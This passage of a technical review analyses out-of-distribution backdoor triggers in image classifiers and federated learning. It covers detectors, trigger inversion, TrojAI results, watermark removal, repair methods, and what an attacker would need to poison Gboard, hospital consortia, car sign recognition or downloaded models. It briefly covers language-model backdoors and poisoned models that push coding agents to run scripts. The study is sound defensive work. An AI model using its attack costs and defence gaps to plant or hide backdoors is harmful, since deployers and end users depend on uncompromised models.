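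## Tests on trained models: rejecting unfamiliar inputs and removing backdoors

BNGuard and similar defences examine the updates that clients send during training. The owner of a finished model may not have access to those updates, because someone else trained the model or secure aggregation hid them. The owner can still check each input and reject anything unfamiliar, or look for a backdoor in the model and try to remove it.

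### How an OOD detector scores an input

An OOD detector gives each input *x* a score *S*(*x*), and the system accepts the input only if the score reaches a threshold *λ*. Many detectors work on a trained model without changing it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 of these detectors on 56 versions of an ImageNet classifier, each trained in a different way.

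The simplest score is the model's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any class. The network calculates the probabilities from raw class scores called logits. A second common score, energy, uses the logits directly. With logits *z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>K</sub> for *K* classes, and with the sign chosen so that a higher score means a more familiar input, the two are

$$S_{\text{conf}}(x)=\max_c \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x)=\log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

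Suppose a photograph produces the logits 8, 2 and 1, and a strange image produces 4, −2 and −3. The gaps between the logits are the same, so the confidence is 99.7% for both. The energy scores are 8.0 and 4.0, so a threshold of 6 would reject only the strange image.

Other detectors measure distance in feature space, usually using the values that enter the network's final layer. One of them rejects an input if even the nearest training examples are far from it in that space.

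Researchers usually report two measures of a detector's performance. AUROC is the probability that a random ordinary input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs.

Krumpl and colleagues found that confidence partly measures how hard an image is to classify. Its AUROC for separating OOD images from ordinary ones was 90.7% when the model classified the ordinary images correctly, but only 67.7% when it misclassified them. A strict confidence threshold would therefore reject many legitimate but difficult images. The nearest-neighbour score's AUROC fell less, from 89.1% to 84.0%.

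### Results for near and far triggers

Benchmarks divide OOD images into near-OOD images, which show unseen classes similar to the known ones, and far-OOD images, which differ greatly in content or style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) lists CIFAR-100 photographs as near, and handwritten digits and house numbers as far. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) also describes getting OOD test images by leaving a class out of training, as Neves did with dogs and camels. Neves's triggers are therefore near-OOD, while Xu and colleagues' digits are far-OOD.

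The difference greatly affects detection. The table shows results from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), whose detector uses CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions.

| Ordinary images | OOD images | AUROC | OOD images let through (FPR95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 91.8% | 37.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits (far) | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 84.2% | 60.1% |
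| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits (far) | 99.97% | 0.01% |
| ImageNet | NINCO, objects from other classes (near) | 84.2% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 96.7% | 18.2% |

A detector this good would stop almost every digit before it reached the classifier, which would block Xu and colleagues' standard attack. It would be much less effective against camels. If camels got through as often as the near-OOD images did on CIFAR-100, a backdoor with a 98% success rate would still work on about 59% of them. The detector would also wrongly reject some ordinary inputs, since a threshold that accepts 95% of them rejects 500 out of every 10,000.

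Simpler detectors can be much worse. *RankOOD* (2025) reports an average error rate of 54.8% on near-OOD sets and 35.4% on far-OOD sets for the plain confidence score, and 79.1% and 61.7% for a detector based on distance in feature space.

An owner also can't assume that a detector with good published results will work on a different model. In Krumpl and colleagues' study, the type of OOD image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of detector and model explained another 21%. Results varied more across models and detectors for digits and grey clothing pictures than for near-OOD images, so even digits are not always easy to detect. Some training methods that raised a model's accuracy made detection worse. None of the 56 models had a backdoor, but poisoning also changes training and could affect the scores.

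### When a backdoored model scores its own trigger

Poisoning could make poisoned inputs look familiar under these scores. The training loss on a poisoned sample is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the target label. Training reduces this loss by raising *p*, and a high *p* indicates a familiar input under a confidence score.

For example, a clean model might label a digit "aeroplane" with 40% confidence, and a 70% threshold would reject it. After the attack, the confidence might be 99%, higher than for many real aeroplanes. The energy score would probably rise too, since training increases the target label's logit.

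A distance score depends heavily on which images the owner uses for comparison. If they are all clean photographs, a digit may still look unfamiliar, because the model can learn to classify it as an aeroplane without giving it a similar internal representation. But if the owner uses training data that cont

ains the poisoned samples, a new digit will have many close neighbours. In Xu and colleagues' standard simulation, the pooled data would contain about 3,000 digits.

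A score from an independent model, such as CLIP, avoids this problem if the attacker had no influence on that model. The detector compares inputs with the classes in the task, so digits still score as unfamiliar whatever the classifier has learned about them. Using an independent model doesn't make near-OOD triggers easier to detect than they were in the benchmarks.

No published experiment appears to compare the two kinds of score on an OOD backdoor. A simple test would be to train one classifier with the poisoned samples and another without them, then measure how well each classifier's own score and an independent score separate the triggers from ordinary images.

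The closest experiments use added patterns. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) treats images with added triggers as OOD and reports strong detection results. It notes that these images differ from clean ones only in their pixels, whereas an unaltered image of a camel differs in its subject. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (2024) also uses an OOD detector to find backdoored inputs and needs only a few clean samples.

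Another kind of test measures how stable the model's output is. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) changes parts of a picture and checks whether the model still detects the same objects. When the researchers added objects, the results changed more for triggered pictures than for clean ones. Their examples include a backdoor triggered by a person and an umbrella appearing together, so the trigger need not be an artificial pattern. This kind of test could be useful when the trigger is a camel, because it doesn't require the trigger to look unfamiliar.

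Taghavi and Mirzaei (2024) showed in *Backdooring Outlier Detection Methods* that attackers can backdoor outlier detection itself, so an owner who relies on a detector must also protect it.

### Evidence from ownership watermarks

The ownership watermarks described earlier are also backdoors, triggered by a secret set of unrelated images. A thief trying to remove a watermark faces much the same problem as an owner trying to remove an OOD backdoor, so several years of watermark research provide evidence about how well such backdoors survive attempts to remove them.

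In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), the owner seals the trigger images and their labels in a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, so the owner can't choose them after seeing how a rival's model behaves. The paper's formal model assumes that a classifier assigns random labels to inputs that have no correct one. With ten possible labels and 100 trigger images, an unrelated model would then match the owner's labels on about ten images.

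This assumption can be badly wrong, since Neves's clean models labelled about 66% of dogs "cat". An owner who used pictures of dogs, all labelled "cat", could accuse an innocent developer. Giving each image a random label solves this, because a model that favours one class will match only about a tenth of the labels.

The 2018 paper also defines a persistent backdoor as one for which any procedure that turns the marked model into an accurate, unmarked model could also turn an arbitrary model into an accurate one in the same time. Removing the mark is then as hard for a thief as training a new model.

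#### Fine-tuning, pruning and copying

The two-dimensional example from the theory section shows why some ways of removing a backdoor work better than others. In that example, the classifier's score is *x*<sub>1</sub> + *c* *x*<sub>2</sub>, every clean point has *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0, and the attacker has made *c* negative.

Fine-tuning on clean data has no effect, because clean points never change *c*. Pruning removes parameters that clean inputs hardly use, so it sets *c* to zero. With *c* = −1, the point (0.2, 2.5) scored −2.3 and got the attacker's label. After pruning, it scores 0.2 and gets the other label, while the scores of the clean points stay the same.

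Copying a model means training a new one on the labels the original gives to many inputs. This also removes the backdoor if all the inputs have *x*<sub>2</sub> = 0, because the labels then contain no information about *c* and the copy does not inherit the attacker's value. *Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for linear models, where a copy cannot reproduce the original's behaviour on the watermark if the original's representations of the copier's inputs are at right angles to those of the watermark images.

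In a real network, unfamiliar and ordinary images share many features, so the separation is less sharp. But the example suggests a trade-off for the attacker. A trigger far from the clean data is easy to plant and hard to erase by training on that data, but it should be more vulnerable to pruning and copying than a trigger that shares features with the main task.

Watermark designers therefore began to create this overlap deliberately. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (2020) trains the model to use the same features for the watermark as for its main task. Copies of the model then tend to contain the watermark too, and removing it should harm accuracy. The paper reports that existing backdoor defences were ineffective against the watermark.

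Xiao and colleagues later overcame that advantage with a removal method that needed only 5% of the ordinary data. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate of the entangled watermark by 91.25%, while accuracy fell by only 0.54%. The method makes large changes to ordinary images, gives the results random labels and retrains the model on them together with clean images. This disrupts the boundary between ordinary images and altered versions of them, where most watermarks lie.

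A watermark made of unrelated images does not depend on that boundary. Xiao and colleagues built one by treating varied out-of-domain images as a single class, and at least 70.15% of it survived both copying and their own removal method. This is the closest evidence that whole-image triggers can resist methods designed for added patterns. But they designed the watermark to survive, and an attacker who controls a few federated clients cannot do that to the same extent.

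#### Refusing to answer the owner's test

A thief can evade an ownership check without removing the watermark by rejecting the owner's test images. *Have You Stolen My Model?* (2018) examined ways of evading ownership checks in the same year that the early watermark designs appeared. If the trigger set consists of abstract pictures and the model's task is to classify animals, an OOD detector could detect and block them. Xiao and colleagues therefore list stealth among the properties a watermark needs. The owner of a model with an OOD backdoor can use the same kind of detector to block triggers, but in both cases it is weak against triggers that resemble the task's own images.

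### Searching a model for its trigger

Another approach, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to the trigger. Its largest test was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams received trained models and had to say which ones contained a backdoor, or "trojan". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, calls trigger inversion arguably TrojAI's most successful method.

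In its basic form for images, trigger inversion looks for a small pattern that makes the model give many different pictures the same label. A mask *m* specifies which pixels to replace, and *p* holds the replacement pixels. For each possible target label *t*, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \sum_{x}\mathcal L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot p),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 ,$$

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, *f* is the model and 𝓛 is the loss. The last term penalises large masks, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. If one label needs a much smaller mask than the others, it is probably the target of a backdoor.

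If the attacker used a sticker of 3 by 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 images, the search might find a mask of about nine pixels for the target label and masks of 100 or more for the others. With an OOD backdoor triggered by handwritten digits, the mask has to replace all 1,024 pixels to turn a photograph into a digit. Replacing all 1,024 with a picture of an aeroplane will also make a clean model classify the image as an aeroplane, so a mask that covers the whole image is not evidence of a backdoor. The penalty also steers the search away from such a mask.

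The search could still succeed by accident. If the model has learned to label anything with a black border "aeroplane", adding the border to a photograph might be enough to get that label, and the search might find a mask of moderate size. The published work on OOD triggers does not include a test of this.

Reese and colleagues acknowledge that trigger inversion assumes a trigger that is "consistent and small". Some TrojAI triggers were colour filters over the whole image, which were harder to find because there was no compact patch to locate, but even these were applied to ordinary pictures. In five rounds of image classification, the best trigger-inversion results ranged from 0.86 to 0.93 AUROC, where 1 means perfect separation of backdoored models from clean ones. These scores do not measure how well the methods would find a backdoor triggered by an unaltered picture of something unfamiliar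 to the model, such as a camel.

Research definitions have the same limitation. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad and colleagues define a trigger as a function that makes a small change to an input, which doesn't cover OOD triggers because they have no original input to change.

#### Methods that do not look for a pattern

Weight analysis, the other main approach in TrojAI, looks for statistical signs of a backdoor in the model's parameters. It needs no inputs, so it does not have to assume that the trigger is small. It worked best on small models when the teams had reference models to compare them with, and much less well on large ones. Many of these detectors learn from examples of backdoored models, and the TrojAI image models all had added triggers. To use weight analysis against OOD backdoors, a defender would probably have to train a new set of backdoored models as examples.

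For language models, one TrojAI team searched for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Their method tries possible first words and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty, as it would if it had memorised a fixed reply. It scored perfectly in one round of the programme, but that round had only 24 models, half of them for training the detectors. The triggers and replies were also fixed phrases. Given the word "mercury", a backdoored model would complete its own trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer".

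Reese and colleagues still describe backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. The future events and themes discussed earlier are triggers of this kind. Searching for a fixed reply would not work well on the fish-recipe models because they gave many different harmful answers.

### Repairing the model

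According to Reese and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model. In one TrojAI test on traffic-sign classifiers, a simple form of pruning reduced the attack success rate to 24%, but it also lowered the backdoored models' accuracy to 71%. The same pruning lowered clean models' accuracy to 51%, so pruning every model as a precaution would do a lot of damage.

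Another method left the weights unchanged and corrected the model's internal values as it processed each image. It was trained on 288 models, half of which had backdoors triggered by patches. It reduced the attack success rate to 7%, with accuracy of 96% on backdoored models and 98% on clean ones. When the trigger is a sticker on a stop sign, the correction should restore the label "stop sign", but when the trigger is a picture of a tree, a sign classifier has no correct label to restore. Methods that clean the input have the same problem, because removing the trigger would mean removing the tree.

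Even for added triggers, repairs often fail outside the conditions in which researchers developed them. In *The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. On ImageNet, only one of the defences they tested almost eliminated the backdoors while keeping accuracy high, at about 71%. That method works on the data before training, so it cannot help someone who has only the trained model.

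Many defences also harmed models that had no backdoor. When the researchers applied them to clean CIFAR-100 data, average accuracy ranged from 3.6% to 82.4%, depending on the defence. They used default settings, which may have made some defences look worse than they are. All five attacks altered ordinary images, so the researchers did not test OOD triggers here either.

A repair that suppresses the original trigger may also leave the model vulnerable to other triggers. In tests on CIFAR-10 by Abad and colleagues (2026), two repair methods cut the original trigger's success rate to between 7% and 21%, but other patterns still produced the target label at least 63% of the time. Some of this may be ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples, since the main results do not show how often similar patterns fool a clean model. With an OOD backdoor, an owner might similarly train the model to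 ignore camels while llamas still activate the backdoor.

An owner who has discovered the trigger must also decide how the model should respond to it. If the trigger is a sticker on a road sign, the owner can retrain the model on stickered signs with their correct labels. A picture of a camel has no correct label among the sign classes, so the owner could add a class for "none of these" or train the model to give every label the same low probability. Some OOD detectors use a similar idea. *AOE* (2026), for example, uses a large set of outlier images that share no classes with the task or the test images.

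Training on such a set could provide the correction that honest clients cannot. It might weaken an OOD backdoor even if the owner doesn't know the trigger, provided that the outliers include inputs similar to it. This seems more promising than searching for a small pattern, but it too needs testing on a model with an OOD backdoor.

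## Evidence from deployed systems: where the attack is feasible

There appears to be no public report of a real attack in which an OOD input triggered a planted backdoor. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) describes four prominent poisoning cases, none of which involves such a trigger: the corruption of Microsoft's chatbot Tay by users; tampering with Wikipedia and the image collection LAION; a Russian-linked network of websites; and a research study on doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Neves treats the camel collision behind Neves's study as an accident, so it is not an example either.

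The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. According to *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, none of the surveys and analyst reports it checked gives a figure for how often data poisoning of any kind occurs. An OOD backdoor would also be easy to mistake for an ordinary error. The next best evidence comes from comparing the simulations with deployed systems.

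### How many phones an attacker could control

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) estimates what share of clients an attacker could realistically control in federated learning. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs such systems. An attacker who can change only the data on a phone might reach up to 0.1% of clients. Altering the update itself requires breaking into the phone, which is much harder, so an attacker might do this on up to 0.01% of clients. These upper estimates come from earlier surveys and discussions among experts, and nobody has counted compromised phones.

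Earlier research on attacks assumed that an attacker could control up to 25% of devices. Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, has about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Gboard itself. Google's older system trained a Japanese language model for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. The table compares that run with the simulations of OOD triggers and the 2021 estimates.

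| Setting | Clients | Clients per round | Attacker share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, institutions | 20 | 20 | 20% or 45% |
| Xu and colleagues, devices | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Neves, devices chosen at random | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1% or 1% |
| Gboard's Japanese model | 8.5 million | 6,500 | Unknown |
| Shejwalkar and colleagues, phones | Thousands to billions | A small fraction | Up to 0.1% (data only) or 0.01% (whole update) |
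| Shejwalkar and colleagues, institutions | 2 to 100 | All | No estimate |

The refined attack by Xu and colleagues needs control of the client's training as well as its data, so the 0.01% ceiling applies to it. They simulated a share of 20%, which is 2,000 times as high. The plain version needs only falsely labelled data, so the 0.1% ceiling applies. Even the 1% that Neves considers realistic is well above both ceilings.

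#### What a small share can do

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning is highly robust in practice. When 0.1% of clients had poisoned data, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%, even with plain averaging. However, they tested attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, which honest clients' data directly counteract. The same data don't counteract an OOD backdoor in this way, because they contain no correctly labeled examples of the trigger inputs.

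In the two-dimensional example from the theory section, where honest training never moves the parameter *c*, an attacker with a 0.1% share changes the sign of *c* in round 693, and one with a 0.01% share does so in round 6,932. The Japanese model's 3,000 rounds would be too few for the smaller share, but Google trained an English model for more than 8,600 rounds, which would be enough. Honest training disturbs the backdoor in a real network, so these figures are closer to a best case for the attacker. Still, Neves succeeded with one client in 1,000, given enough rounds.

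That client supplied one of ten updates whenever the server chose it. In a Gboard round of 6,500 phones, 0.1% of the clients would be six or seven phones. The attacker's average influence is the same in both cases, but in Gboard it would be spread evenly over the rounds instead of coming in bursts. Neither Neves nor Xu and colleagues simulated rounds that large, so the effect of this difference is unknown.

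#### What the phones would cost

Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a phone at about $25, so 0.01% of a billion phones would cost an attacker $2.5 million. But only some of the phones with the keyboard help to train any one model. For the Japanese model, 0.01% of the 8.5 million participants is 850 phones, which would cost about $21,000. An attacker may therefore be able to afford the same percentage for a model with fewer users, even if it seems too expensive for the whole service.

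Besides acquiring the phones, the attacker must get past Android's checks for tampered devices and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that someone with such a network of phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. They also assume that the operator can keep out large numbers of fake accounts. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, allow the attacker to add fake clients, which would be much cheaper than buying phones if the operator's checks failed.

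In Google's older system, the server was more likely to choose phones that were available often or at unpopular times. An attacker could keep phones plugged in and connected all day, which might have let them take part more often than other phones. The operator limited this by making each phone wait before taking part again, for example for six days. In the English model's first 5,000 rounds, no phone took part more than eight times.

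### The dilemma of secure aggregation

Xu and colleagues write that federated systems typically use defences on the server, but Shejwalkar and colleagues reported in 2021 that plain averaging was the only rule used in practice to combine updates. The 2021 account fits Google's older system better, because secure aggregation kept the server from examining individual updates.

Clients hide their updates with random numbers that cancel out in the sum. Suppose one phone's update is 0.2 and another's is 0.3, and the two phones secretly agree on the number 7.1. The first adds it and sends 7.3, while the second subtracts it and sends −6.8. The server adds the two messages and gets the correct total, 0.5, but it cannot tell whether the original updates were 0.2 and 0.3 or −9.5 and 10.

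*Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes this as a guarantee against an honest but curious server, one that follows the protocol but would read private data if it could. Users have good reason to want this protection, since an update can reveal something about the data used to compute it. But Multi-Krum, FLAME and BNGuard all require access to each client's update. Even a simple limit on the size of updates becomes harder to enforce, because the phone has to apply it and a compromised phone could skip that step.

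In *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024) used a single malicious client to plant backdoors in models trained with four widely available frameworks, including Google's TensorFlow Federated. They tested the frameworks in a laboratory, without the client checks and other safeguards of a live service. They also warn that existing defences are usually incompatible with the cryptography in federated systems.

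Differential privacy can limit an attacker's influence without revealing individual updates to the server. It adds random noise during training so that the finished model depends very little on any one participant. Shi and colleagues found that it weakened their backdoors somewhat but reduced the model's performance too much. Google can add more noise with less harm to performance because it averages updates from thousands of phones per round. But the protection weakens when many phones work together, as an attacker's phones would.

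#### Google's newer system

Google has since moved the training of Gboard models into trusted execution environments, protected parts of a server's processor that keep data hidden from the server's operator. InfoQ (2025) reported that Gboard was already using such hardware to discover new words in more than 900 languages. In the training system that Daly and colleagues describe, phones upload encrypted training data, and only programs approved in advance can decrypt it.

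Phones no longer calculate updates, so an attacker can only upload false data, not alter an update directly. The refined OOD attack would not work in its published form because it depends on changing how the client trains, but the plain attack still could. Each phone also gets an equal number of turns, so keeping a phone constantly available no longer helps the attacker.

The new design could also ease the dilemma, because an approved program could check each phone's data for poisoning inside the protected hardware without showing the data to anyone, though Daly and colleagues do not describe such a check. The operator still cannot look at the data, so no employee would notice a false label. The approved programs are public, so outsiders can verify the privacy protections, but an attacker might also learn what a check looks for.

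The Japanese model now used data from 17.8 million phones, so an attacker would need 1,780 phones instead of 850 to reach the same 0.01% share.

A backdoor in a keyboard model would also do limited harm. These models have at most 10 million parameters and help suggest and correct words. An unfamiliar phrase could trigger an offensive suggestion, which the user can ignore, or a wrong automatic correction, which the user might miss.

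### Consortia of hospitals or firms

Hospitals that train a model together form a small group whose members know one another. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider attacks through altered model updates unlikely in such groups, because contracts bind the members and professional staff maintain their software. They also found that poisoned data had no effect on general accuracy in this setting, even when the updates were simply averaged, but this does not rule out an OOD backdoor.

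In a small group, a single compromised member makes up a large share of the clients. One hospital out of 20 is 5%, which would be enough to change the sign of *c* in round 14 of the two-dimensional example. The standard simulation by Xu and colleagues has a realistic number of institutions, but its attacker controls four of the 20. Four separate break-ins seem unlikely unless the hospitals share a supplier or some software. One dishonest employee with access to a hospital's training data seems more plausible, and Hershkovitz counts insiders among the most dangerous attackers.

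The central server does not receive the patients' images, but each hospital's staff can view them and would easily notice a photograph of a tree among chest X-rays. A knee X-ray is also OOD for a model that diagnoses chest diseases, but it could pass for a filing mistake. If the backdoored model later labelled another knee X-ray "pneumonia", a doctor would probably recognise the error. The risk is greater if software acts on the result before anyone looks at the image, for example by moving a patient up a waiting list.

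A consortium can also check what software its members run. Intel's OpenFL, as Daly and colleagues describe it, uses protected hardware on both the server and the members' machines so that the server can verify the training code before accepting an update. This would stop a member from changing the training procedure, but not from training on falsely labelled images.

Contracts discourage attacks partly because members can be held responsible. But if the consortium uses secure aggregation, it may discover a backdoor without being able to tell which hospital planted it. A small group could agree to let a trusted party see individual updates, which would be much harder to arrange with millions of phone users.

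### From a roadside tree to a false stop sign

Before the roadside tree suggested by Xu and colleagues can affect a car, four things have to happen in turn:

1. The camera captures the tree clearly enough.
2. A detector picks out part of the tree as a possible sign.
3. A classifier gives that part of the image the target label.
4. The car's software accepts the result and displays a sign or changes how the car drives.

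The published simulations tested only the third step, using pre-cropped images. In a real car, the detector might never pass the tree to the classifier. *Rogue Signs* (2018) describes a similar safeguard, in which a recognition system discarded a harmless non-sign because the system's confidence was low. A backdoor could raise the classifier's confidence, but this would not help the attacker if the detector had already ignored the tree.

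Some systems find and classify objects with a single network, so a backdoor could affect both steps. The attacker would have to train the model to detect a tree in a full street scene as a sign, which is a different task from labelling a cropped picture. Because commercial systems are closed, outsiders generally cannot tell which design a car uses or whether its maker trains it with federated learning.

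#### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), an early test, showed that specially altered signs could consistently fool one commercial car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024, putting printed stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs to try to hide them from the cars. The stickers came from three published attacks, which the researchers had rebuilt and tuned on publicly available machine-learning models.

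The researchers tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack in an empty rooftop car park, with three runs each. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved stop signs and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%. In the original papers, the attacks had an average success rate of 51.6% on models other than those used to design them.

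The tests used adversarial examples made without access to the target models, so the low success rate does not show that backdoors would fail. It does show that an attack's success on a research model can be a poor predictor of its success in a car.

One reason may be that many cars keep a detected sign in memory. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker must prevent detection at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a single false detection is enough to make a false sign appear.

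An OOD trigger creates a false sign, so this memory would help the attacker. Suppose the detector passes part of a tree to the classifier in 1% of video frames, and the backdoor labels 95% of those parts as stop signs. The chance of a false sign is then 0.95% per frame. If the car sees the tree in 20 frames and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false sign is about 17%. A sticker that hides a stop sign in 95% of frames would hide it in all 20 only 36% of the time.

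In reality, successive frames look alike, so the errors would not be independent. If the detector ignores a tree in one frame, it will probably ignore it in the next, so an attacker would do better to look for a tree that the detector often misclassifies as a sign. The car's memory would also make accidental activations more frequent.

Wang and colleagues judged their attacks by whether the car displayed the sign. A driver can ignore a false stop sign on a display, but a car that responds automatically to one might brake in traffic.

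### Centrally collected data

When a company collects all its training data in one place, an attacker needs a way to add both the unfamiliar inputs and their false labels. Putting an object where the company's cameras will photograph it is not enough if employees label the pictures. They would label a picture of a tree "not a sign" or remove it, and the correct label would help protect the model.

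An employee, a labelling contractor or an intruder could change the labels. *Planting false realities in the AI training pipeline*, by the security firm Mitiga, describes an incident in which an intruder reached a company's training data through a flaw in a web application. Mitiga anonymised and generalised some of the details and does not mention an OOD trigger. An attacker with this access does not need to control any clients, but the company can inspect the dataset and compare it with earlier copies.

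Data from the public web are easier to poison because the text around a picture often supplies its label. Anyone can publish a picture of an unrelated object with a misleading caption. Hershkovitz argues that neither people nor software can properly check such large collections. An attacker may also need few poisoned examples, since 250 documents were enough in the largest experiment on language models. However, an attacker has little control over which pages a developer collects and keeps.

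### Outsourced training and downloaded models

A contractor who trains a model for someone else controls the data, the labels and the training process, and the buyer may receive only the finished model. A buyer who also receives the dataset can look for false labels, but a dishonest contractor could hand over a copy without them. The buyer could avoid the backdoor by retraining the model on that copy, but would lose much of the benefit of outsourcing.

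Downloaded models carry a similar risk, and one malicious model can reach many users. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and model files can make coding agents run malicious programs. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, a French news report, describes a researcher who planted a backdoor in a publicly available model for less than $100. These attackers aren't constrained by the small shares that limit a federated attack.

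Recent malicious downloads have used simpler methods than a learned trigger. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that a scan of 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, found five malicious ones with a total of 2,428 downloads. Two had a remote-control program for Windows attached to the model file. The other three contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script. In all five, the harmful part was in the file or its prompt template, where a scanner can find it. Such a scan would not reveal a backdoor in a model's weights, so it can't be used to estimate how common those backdoors are.

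An attacker who controls the whole model can choose almost any trigger, and a sticker or a secret phrase may be easier to use at the right moment than an unfamiliar object. An out-of-distribution trigger is therefore not necessarily the best choice for attackers with the most control.

### Five conditions for a harmful attack

An OOD backdoor is most dangerous when the attacker can get false labels into training, nobody catches them, and the finished system acts on the trigger. The table applies five conditions to each setting. Outsourced training and downloaded models come closest to meeting all the training conditions, but whether a backdoor causes harm depends on how the buyer uses the model.

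| Setting | Attacker controls training data? | Nobody inspects the data? | Single updates hidden or unfiltered? | Unfamiliar inputs reach the model? | False label causes an action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones with secure aggregation | A very small share | Yes | Yes, hidden | Yes, for a keyboard | Sometimes, through automatic correction |
| Phones with training in protected server hardware | A very small share | No person can; a program could | Phones send data, not updates | Yes, for a keyboard | Sometimes, through automatic correction |
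| Hospitals or firms | Probably one member at most | No, members can check their own data | Depends on the agreement | Probably seldom | Depends on whether staff review the result |
| Road-sign recognition in cars | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Only if the detector passes them on | Depends on whether the car reacts automatically |
| Data labelled by a company | Only through an insider, contractor or intruder | No | No client updates | Depends on the product | Depends on the product |
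| Data from the public web | A small part | Largely, because of its size | No client updates | Depends on the product | Depends on the product |
| Outsourced training | Yes, if the contractor is dishonest | Often, from the buyer's side | No client updates | Depends on the buyer's system | Depends on the buyer's system |
| Downloaded model | Yes, if the publisher is dishonest | Usually, from the user's side | No client updates | Depends on the user's system | Depends on the user's system |
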